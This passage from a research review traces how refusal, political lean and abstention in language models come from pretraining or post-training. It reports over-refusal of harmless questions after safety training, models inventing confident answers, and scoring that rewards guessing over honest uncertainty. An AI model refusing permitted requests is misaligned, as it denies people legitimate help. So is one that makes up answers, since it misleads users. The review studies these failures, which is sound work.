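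Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They started from Pythia base models of three sizes and used four factual datasets, from which they removed the few items with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements. Word patterns might explain the result for one dataset, but not for the other three.

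Both kinds of reward model leaned left on climate change and labour unions but right on taxation. This pattern could arise if the base model learned in pretraining to associate factual-sounding claims with particular political positions. On some topics, one side's statements may also fit the evidence better. Fulay and colleagues don't identify the cause, and they didn't train a chat model on these rewards, so the effect on a chat model's answers is unknown.

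The balanced format comes mostly from post-training. Base models can write two-sided answers, but examples, instructions and rewards make such answers the default, though a restrictive prompt can still undo this. Supervised examples alone may be enough to produce the format, so it is not evidence of RLHF by itself. The models' political lean probably gets its direction from pretraining, and the supervised data, which is more lopsided, may strengthen it. Preference training could plausibly add to the lean, but no comparison here separates its effect from that of the supervised data. The most direct test would be to change the political content of the training data and measure how far the model's positions move, which Ceron and colleagues leave to future work.

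## Refusing harmful requests

When a user asks a chatbot for help embezzling money from an employer, the model has to distinguish this from an ordinary question about company accounts, decide to decline, and word the refusal. It could learn each of these at a different stage of training. Web text alone might teach it that embezzlement is a crime, for example, without teaching it that an assistant should refuse to help. Fu and colleagues, however, credited the whole behaviour to RLHF and a content filter.

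A model's refusals are generally much easier to remove than its knowledge, and a model can still recognise harm after it becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on chat models fine-tuned on harmless data, as a company might do to adapt a model to its business. In 84 of 138 cases, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, yet the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

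### Refusals by base models

Many base models refuse some harmful requests, so refusal doesn't come entirely from post-training. In a test from September 2024, the base versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The test counted only responses that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed some refusals.

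Critics replied that some of these were not base models in the ordinary sense. Alibaba reports that it added instruction data to Qwen2's pretraining and used Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. It may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which may have left fewer examples of people answering harmful requests. Both companies trained these models after ChatGPT's release, so their web data could also include ChatGPT's refusals.

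LLaMA 1 can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's outputs, because Meta collected its training data before ChatGPT existed, yet it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, and in some it only said that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to help. Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused only 13%. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused every request, again often by saying it was unable to help. This is probably because replies such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" are common on the web and become more likely when the text introduces the speaker as an assistant. A base model can therefore refuse without distinguishing a harmful request from a difficult one.

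Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, measured refusal in three other base models. Llama 3 8B refused 48% of a set of harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 7B 35% and Mistral 7B 16%. The test used only about 50 requests, so the figure for Llama is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. On another set of 159 requests, Llama refused 55% and Qwen 61%, so the rate also depends heavily on the requests used.

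Yu and colleagues then searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small set of units in the feed-forward layers that can produce refusals while the other units in those layers are inactive. Less than 1% of the units were enough to refuse every harmful request in the test. This is good evidence that a base model can refuse, but not that the circuit determines when it should, because the search rewarded refusals of harmful requests without penalising refusals of harmless ones. A circuit that refused everything would have scored just as well.

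They also trained Llama 3 8B to refuse and repeated the circuit search as training went on. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of units in both by the number in either. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell gradually from 98% to 78%, and circuits found after several training steps overlapped with the base model's by about 60%. This suggests that tuning gradually modified an existing mechanism, but much of the apparent continuity may come from the search method. Each search started from the previous circuit, and independent searches of the same checkpoint produced circuits that overlapped by only 26%.

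A base model's refusals can also depend on how its response begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that different opening words lead to different ways of refusing or complying, which correspond to different types of training data. Their experiments on mathematics show that training data can create such links. The midtraining data of OLMo 3 7B contained many synthetic solutions, 83% of which opened with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout this data and retrained the model. When its responses began with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original text. A base model could similarly learn ways of refusing from its training data.

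### Moral content and refusal in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 is useful for separating recognising a harmful request from refusing it, because the Allen Institute publishes checkpoints from pretraining and from each stage of post-training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used the checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version to trace, through training, how the model represents moral content and which direction in its internal activity governs refusal.

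Reblitz-Richardson found the representation of moral content by comparing the model's activity on pairs of similar texts. For example, a driver stops to help a cyclist who has fallen in one text, and only slows down behind a cyclist in the other. Comparing the average activity on each kind of text gives a direction for moral content, and Du and colleagues used the same method to find the truth direction. Three datasets gave three distinct directions, which together define a small region that Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace.

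Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. For directions a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / ( ‖a‖ ‖b‖ )

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. It equals 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the moral subspace was about 30 degrees from its form at the end of pretraining (a cosine of 0.869). The cosine rose to 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then turned the subspace about 40 degrees from the base model's version (a cosine of 0.757), and preference training and reinforcement learning barely moved it further. At every checkpoint, a simple classifier separated moral from neutral texts with 100% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson describes this as moral comprehension that comes from pretraining. "Comprehension"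 may be too strong, since the classifier's accuracy shows only that the model's activity differs between the two kinds of text.

The refusal direction developed differently. In the tuned model, it separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, measured just before the reply begins. Reblitz-Richardson looked for a possible precursor in the base model by comparing harmful and harmless requests in the same way. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees.

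The precursor is probably real, but it is weak. Its cosine with the final direction is 0.155, while two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional activity have an average cosine of about 0.012, ignoring the sign. That baseline is too low, because a model's activity varies much more along some directions than others, which makes unrelated directions look more alike. Reblitz-Richardson therefore used a matched null, a comparison with random directions that follow the same pattern of variation. Their cosines were below 0.070 in 95% of cases, and the precursor's is about twice that threshold.

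Separate halves of the prompts gave nearly identical directions, so measurement noise doesn't explain the low figure. The precursor also didn't move closer to the eventual refusal direction late in pretraining, as their cosine similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training largely built the refusal direction, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that the refusal directions of base and tuned Llama models have little in common.

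Reblitz-Richardson compares the 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, but the 0.999 measures stability within pretraining, while the 0.155 compares the base model with the tuned one. The moral subspace's figure between the base and tuned models is 0.757. That is still far above 0.155, so the conclusion holds, but post-training did change how the model represents moral content. The test also compares the refusal direction only before and after all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of training on example conversations from that of preference training.

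A further experiment, by Reblitz-Richardson, tested what the decision to refuse depends on. It used 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help keeping honest records of them. While the model processed one request, the experiment replaced part of its activity with activity from the other and measured how far this moved the model along two directions: its refusal direction and one that reflects whether it judges an action to be right or wrong. The table shows the share of the full effect that remained when the replacement covered only a limited number of moral directions.

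| Moral directions replaced | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Replacing more moral directions in OLMo 3 changed the model's judgment more, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after the first three. Replacing a single direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had 33% of the full effect on refusal, at least as much as replacing all 16 moral directions. About three-quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral subspace. Refusal in OLMo 3 therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm and to make little use of the other moral content that the model represents.

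The evidence for this contrast is limited. One estimate of the difference between judgment and refusal has a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The flat pattern for refusal did appear again in new pairs. The experiment also measured movement along an internal direction rather than whether the model refused. OLMo 3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded test, which left few refusals to study.

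Reblitz-Richardson ran the full causal test only on OLMo 3, the model with published checkpoints, and used smaller tests to check whether the pattern held in three others. It did not hold in Llama 3.1 8B, where replacing moral content had 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% on judgment, while replacing the harm direction alone had only 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on a broad range of moral content. The result for Qwen 2.5 7B was inconclusive. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the refusal direction was close to the harm direction, as in OLMo 3, but this is only a correlation.

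gpt-oss-20b, the last of these models, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning can change whether it refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that described a harmless request as harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. So recognition of harm before a response begins doesn't always settle whether a model refuses.

### Learning to refuse from answers alone

A fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence that recognition of harmful requests comes from pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning normally pairs each request with an answer, so a model could learn both what counts as harmful and how to respond. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) describes response tuning, which trains a base model on the answers alone, so the model sees refusals without the requests that led to them.

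The models were trained on 1,000 answers from the LIMA dataset plus up to 500 refusals. They were then tested on four sets of harmful requests and, separately, on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the share of requests refused and includes models trained on complete pairs of requests and answers for comparison.

| Base model | Answers only, no refusals added | Answers only, 500 refusals | Complete pairs, 500 refusals | Harmless questions refused (answers only, 500 refusals) |
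|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 85% | 77% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 72% | 80% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 41% | 69% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24% | 35% | 69% | 18% |

Llama and the larger Gemma model were trained on refusals without any examples of harmful requests, yet they learned to refuse most such requests. They still answered most of the harmless questions, so they hadn't simply learned to refuse more of everything. The refusals usually gave a reason, such as that the assistant cannot help with a crime. To match that reason to requests they had never seen, the models had to use what they had learned about crime and harm in pretraining.

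The method worked much less well for Mistral and the smaller Gemma model, which needed the paired requests to reach similar rates. Models that recognise harm therefore don't always learn easily to decline harmful requests. Even the models trained without added refusals declined a quarter or more of harmful requests, much as the base models did in other tests.

An and colleagues found a similar effect without any training. They removed the sample questions from URIAL, the prompt Lin and colleagues used, and left only the sample answers, which included one refusal. The base models handled safe and unsafe requests about as well as with the full prompt.

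An and colleagues' main result, that training on answers alone lets a model follow instructions, also held for the older OLMo 7B. They tested this model because pretraining data may already have included conversations in the same format, and OLMo's developers had confirmed that theirs did not. None of these models had preference training, and neither did the supervised version of Llama that Du and colleagues tested.

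### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Tuned models sometimes refuse questions that only look harmful, a problem called over-refusal. Yu and colleagues measured it with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions with alarming wording. After supervised safety training, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on these rose from 0.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 5.2% to 28.4%. Training the same base models with DPO, a form of preference training, raised the rates to 2.8% and 34.8%. Either method can therefore cause over-refusal, but the comparison doesn't show which is more prone to it because the two used different data.

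*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces the refusal of safe requests to harmless parts of the harmful requests used in training. A request for help making a fake testimonial video has a harmful aim, but it also includes the phrase "Can you help me" and mentions making a video. If these appear in training only before refusals, the model may learn to refuse other requests that contain them.

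To test this, Xue and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful training requests with the harmful intent removed. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They gave the rewritten requests to a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused, before and after supervised safety training. The training minimised

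L = α · L_harmful + (1 − α) · L_harmless

where L_harmful is the error on harmful requests paired with refusals, L_harmless is the error on ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, and α sets the balance between them.

| Harmless requests | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requests with the harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Vaguer versions of the same requests | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

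The last column is unsurprising, since with α = 1 the model trained only on refusals. The result for α = 0.2 is more informative because the model refused 71% of the harmless requests even with most of the weight on helpful answers. The refusal rate fell as the wording moved further from the training examples. Both findings are consistent with the model having learned to associate refusal with harmless features of those examples as well as with harm.

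In another comparison, Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 general requests as the harmless examples, and the trained model refused 96% of a set of grade-school maths problems. When they used only 248 harmless examples based on the rewritten requests, the model refused 1% of the problems. But it complied with more harmful requests, 8% instead of 1.4% on one test, and still refused 59% of a difficult set of harmless ones. Harmless examples seem to help most when they closely resemble the harmful ones, because the model then has to tell them apart by intent.

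The wording of refusals in training data can also affect when a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. In some versions, the refusals in the safety examples began with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", followed by a reason. In others, they gave only the reason. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless questions from XSTest when trained with the stock sentence and 71% when trained without it. Both versions complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test. In another, compliance was 2% with the stock sentence and 6% without it.

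When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with the stock sentence apologised and declined, while the model trained only on reasons explained how. Both declined to explain how to blow up a house. Moving the stock sentence to the end of the training answers raised the share of harmless questions answered to 60%, so its position accounts for part of the effect. Reasons that named the specific harm in the request worked best, raising the share to 80%, although compliance with harmful requests also rose slightly.

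Kim and Kim conclude that a fixed opening for refusals encourages the model to rely on superficial cues such as the words "blow up". A reason for refusing has to differ from one request to the next, so learning to write one requires more attention to what the user wants. The words a model learns to use when refusing therefore also influence which requests it refuses.

### Moving safety training into pretraining

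Developers can also teach a model about safety during pretraining, usually by removing or rewriting unsafe documents. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, instead added safety judgments to the text. They divided each document into short passages and used a small classifier to label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", with the type of harm where relevant. They inserted each label after its passage and put an end-of-text marker after each "Unsafe" label. By learning to predict this text, the model learned to label what it had just written and to stop if it was unsafe.

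Li and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text, then fine-tuned it on conversations with the same kind of labels. They pretrained a second model on ordinary text and introduced the labels only in fine-tuning. The model with labels in both stages identified 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the second model. But 5% of the responses it labelled unsafe were actually safe, compared with 2% for the second model.

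Early safety training made almost no difference to how models handled plainly harmful requests. A conventionally trained model of the same size also refused nearly all of them after fine-tuning. Early safety training did help when the researchers tried to get round the refusals, and the model with labels in both stages was the most robust to these attempts.

Li and colleagues used an artificial world of drugs and their effects to study why removing harmful text may not be enough. In this world, it is acceptable to say that a drug causes heart failure, because patients may need to know about side effects. Telling someone which drug would cause heart failure in another person is harmful. Li and colleagues trained small models on data with all such answers removed. In one set of attempts to get round its refusals, the model still gave harmful answers 31% of the time, because it could reverse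 the facts it had learned. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 54%. With safety labels in the text, the model gave harmful answers in 8% of the attempts and had 75% accuracy on ordinary questions.

These experiments show that developers can partly choose when a model learns to refuse. Pretraining on ordinary text gives a model much of what it needs to recognise harm, but developers have usually taught it to refuse only after pretraining. Li and colleagues taught part of this behaviour during pretraining by making the model practise stopping after unsafe text. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much this would help the larger models that companies now deploy. Among models that learned the labels only in fine-tuning, larger ones were much better at identifying unsafe responses,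 but they still did worse than models that learned the labels in pretraining.

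## Saying "I don't know"

Fu and colleagues were most impressed by ChatGPT's habit of refusing questions outside its knowledge. To do this reliably, a model needs an internal signal that differs between questions it can and can't answer, a link from that signal to words such as "I don't know", and a confidence threshold below which it declines instead of guessing.

These parts can come from different stages of training. A base model may have a good signal of whether it can answer correctly and still make up an answer, because on web pages a question about an actor's date of birth is usually followed by a date. If a tuned model's training never connected phrases like "I don't know" to that signal, it may use them at the wrong times.

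### Confidence before and after tuning

The simplest signal is the probability a model gives to its own answer. It is a reliable guide only if the model is well calibrated, so that when it gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Researchers usually sort answers into bands by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

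Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number of answers. The other two terms are the share of answers in the band that are correct and the average probability of all answers in the band. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured the calibration of Anthropic's base models. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options across a wide range of subjects. This is roughly what one would expect from pretraining, which penalises a model for giving 90% to a token that follows only 60% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, and the model chose that option too rarely.

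OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that post-training can make a model's probabilities a worse guide to what it knows. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 for the post-trained model. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed, so post-training hadn't removed much of the knowledge. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't separate out the effect of RLHF.

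Rewards can cause this kind of damage even when they favour correct answers. Suppose a model's evidence makes option A 60% likely to be right and option B 40%. A model trained to predict text should give A a probability of 60%. A model rewarded for correct answers should always choose A, which makes it right 60% of the time. Choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would make it right only 52% of the time. The probability the model gives A then reflects how often it will choose A, rather than how likely A is to be correct.

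The information may still be recoverable. Kadavath and colleagues tested a version of their model after RLHF and found that it appeared badly calibrated. They then adjusted its temperature, T, which changes each probability p to

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum covers all the options. At T = 2.5, a probability of 95% on one of two options becomes 76%. This single setting largely corrected the model's calibration on three different tests. Changing the temperature never changes which answer is most probable, so RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment can't repair.

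Those results date from 2022 and 2023. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) still described poor calibration after preference training as universal across models and training methods. Its remedy is further fine-tuning that directly penalises calibration error, so the damage is common but not inevitable.

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which questions to decline. If it gave each of four options 25% on every multiple-choice question, and the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters, it would be perfectly calibrated. But its confidence would be the same for every question, so it couldn't separate the questions it can answer from those it can't.

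### Predicting whether an answer is known

Kadavath and colleagues tested that kind of separation. They had their models answer open questions, then asked the models whether each answer was true. With no examples in the prompt, the probability of "true" was usually close to 50% and was not very informative. With examples, answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Showing the model several of its own attempts also helped, especially with short answers.

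They then tried to predict whether the model would answer correctly before it wrote anything. The model attempted each question in a large trivia set 30 times, and the researchers trained an added output to predict the share of correct attempts from the question alone. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". A second version also learned from arithmetic, story completion and Python programming.

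The table gives the largest model's results as AUROC, the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it usually can't. AUROC would be 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
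| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The signal was strong for trivia, and some of it carried over to other subjects. But the version trained only on trivia gave low scores to nearly every story-completion question, so a threshold that worked well for trivia would have made the model decline almost all of them, including many it could answer. Neither version had trained on the grade-school maths problems, and even the broader one was worse than on trivia at separating the problems the model could answer from those it couldn't.

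P(IK) rose when the prompt included a useful hint for a maths problem or a document containing the answer. This suggests that it reflected whether the model could answer in that context, and not just the topic. It could still partly measure how hard a question is for any model, so Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's, so part of P(IK) was specific to the model.

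These experiments show that a base model contains useful information about what it can answer, but not that it would use this information without further training. The researchers trained the whole network, including the added output, to make the prediction.

### From recognising a name to declining a question

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal that pretraining had already produced and traced its effect on refusals after tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once:

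x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the model's activity at one layer, each d is a feature's direction, each a is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The autoencoders were trained on the activity of the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 on pretraining text, so the features predate the chat tuning.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on the names of known and unknown entities, and looked for features that separated the two groups in all four categories.

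Researchers found one feature that was active on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another that was active on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second feature was also active more often on the titles of songs released after the training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features in the chat version of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question, and also one about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

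This is good evidence that the recognition of familiar names came from pretraining, and that tuning made the model decline when that recognition was missing. Google reports including examples of refusals in Gemma 2's tuning data to reduce made-up answers, and Meta documented similar training for Llama 3.1. At least in these models, developers deliberately taught the habit that surprised Fu and colleagues.

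This evidence is limited because the added activity was about twice as large as the model's normal activity at those layers, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. Later parts of the network also need to attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention. The intervention may therefore cause refusals partly by preventing the model from recalling an answer.

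The link was also incomplete. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even when it didn't. In another Gemma chat model, they found a feature that helped predict errors before the answer began, with an AUROC of 0.732. The feature was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The researchers had excluded every question the model declined, so the feature gave some warning of errors the model still made.

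Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default, so the model declines to answer a question unless features for known entities suppress that group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answers because his name activates the known-entity features. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, it declines. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

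The default seems to depend on the chat format. The researchers also gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no sign that it was part of a conversation, and it continued with "pickleball". The same model can therefore refuse in a chat and guess in a plain document, which suggests that it learned to refuse during tuning, as part of the assistant's role.

This mechanism also helps to explain some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Recognising the name had switched off the default of declining, even though the model didn't know the answer. If this happens generally, made-up answers should be most common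 for subjects that a model has encountered often enough to recognise but not to know well.

Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The circuit is probably one part of a larger mechanism.

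### When a guess is worth making

Even with a perfect signal, a model needs a rule for how much confidence is enough. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · c

This is more than 0 when p is greater than c / (1 + c), so that is the threshold. The table applies the threshold to a ten-question test in which the model has a 90% chance of being right on five questions and a 30% chance on the other five.

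| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Threshold | Expected score if it answers all ten | Expected score if it answers only the five likelier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −6 | 3 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but the best policy changes from guessing every time to declining half the questions. Whether a model should say "I don't know" therefore depends on the scoring as well as on what it knows. The threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 80% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will guess too often at c = 3.

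Preference training rarely has such clear scoring, because raters may not notice that an answer is wrong. In its launch note for ChatGPT, OpenAI listed the lack of a "source of truth" during reinforcement learning as one reason invented answers were hard to fix. The effect on the threshold can be large. If raters detect only a fraction d of wrong answers and reward the others as if they were correct, the threshold becomes

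1 − 1 / ( d · (1 + c) )

or 0 if this is negative. With c = 1 and d = 0.5, the threshold is 0. The model should then guess every time, although each detected error costs as much as a correct answer earns. Raters may lower the threshold further through their taste in style, since, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

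Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which corresponds to c = 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing is better than declining to answer. If two models have the same knowledge, one that guesses when it is unsure will score higher than one that answers "I don't know".

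"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from China. In May 2025 the model was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper proposes changing how the main tests are scored. It argues that adding more tests for invented answers probably wouldn't help, because developers would still compete on the main ones.

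This argument depends on developers choosing training methods that raise test scores, because a test score doesn't train a model by itself. The incentive is more direct in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. If a program gives a reward only when the answer is correct, training itself favours guessing over saying "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues also explain why base models guess in the first place, even if their training text contains no errors. They compare generating a valid statement with the task of telling valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that

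error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates an invalid statement. The misclassification rate is how often it would mislabel a statement as valid or invalid if its own probabilities were used to classify them. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which the researchers argue is small after pretraining. If a birthday never appears in the training data, the model has no way to tell the true date from the 364 false ones, so it classifies them poorly and generates errors. By similar reasoning, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

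A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly. The proof therefore shows how a model can be well calibrated and also invent facts. When asked for a date, a base model may give hundreds of possible dates a small probability each, which accurately represents its uncertainty, and still output one of them. It needs further training to write "I don't know" instead.

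### What unfamiliar examples teach

Supervised fine-tuning can give a model the words "I don't know", but it can also teach the model to guess. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, discussed this problem in a public lecture in April 2023, recorded by Berkeley as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. If a contractor writes a correct answer that the model has no way of knowing, that one example teaches the fact poorly, but it can teach the model to give a specific answer to any question of that kind. If the contractor writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, the example teaches it to withhold what it knows.

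In its launch note, OpenAI also says that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the contractor's example shows what the contractor knows. The forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* argues that imitating experts damages calibration. Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues support part of this argument, since training on unknown facts made their model worse at recalling facts it already knew. According to Upcarta's summary, Schulman argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback can help because imitation alone is not enough to prevent invented answers.

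Training ChatGPT to be cautious also made it decline some questions it could answer. According to the launch note, the model could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. A refusal from ChatGPT in 2022 was therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the fact.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model learns from examples that go beyond its knowledge. Their idea is that it can't learn the individual answers easily, so it learns the one response, or mixture of responses, that fits all the unfamiliar examples best:

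P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L( P, s_i )

The sum covers the unfamiliar examples, s_i is the target answer or reward for each one, and L is the training loss. P is the same for every question, so P_unf is in effect the best guess that ignores the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a tuned model would default to this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They first tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. Both models still answered most familiar questions correctly.

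Researchers measured how familiar trivia questions were to a base model by counting how many of 12 attempts it got wrong, then trained three models. The first was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it did so more often the less familiar a new question was. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but assigned to questions at random, and it used the phrase about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

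The comparison between the second and third models is the clearest evidence for the link. Both learned to say "I don't know" from the same number of examples, but only the second learned when to say it. It had no explicit description of what it knew, so it must have used some signal of familiarity from pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach it this, without preference training.

Choosing the right examples is harder than it looks, because a model sometimes guesses correctly and sometimes gets a fact wrong that it can recall in other contexts. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, found that questions labelled as known or unknown from a model's answers overlap in its internal activity. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups and measured how far each question lay from the boundary:

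d(x) = | w · x + b | / ‖w‖

Here x is the model's activity for a question, and w and b define the boundary. The researchers fine-tuned only on the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on trivia. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the relevant questions the model handled correctly with how often its answers or refusals were appropriate.

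| Method | Trivia: answering | Trivia: abstaining | Search questions: answering | Search questions: abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking it to abstain when unsure | 78.7 | 35.3 | 61.4 | 56.3 |
| Tuning on unfiltered questions | 77.3 | 71.6 | 47.0 | 78.1 |
| Tuning on the clearest questions | 80.9 | 73.7 | 54.0 | 78.4 |

On trivia, ordinary tuning doubled the abstention score with little downside. On questions people had typed into a search engine, it also raised the score but made the model considerably worse at answering questions it was able to answer. Clearer examples recovered about half of that loss. The tuned model had learned something general about its knowledge, but the threshold it learned from trivia was too cautious for other questions, much as P(IK) had been in 2022.

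### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can set the threshold more directly, because a developer can choose the reward for declining. If a correct answer earns R, a wrong one costs c and declining earns a, answering is worthwhile when

p > (a + c) / (R + c)

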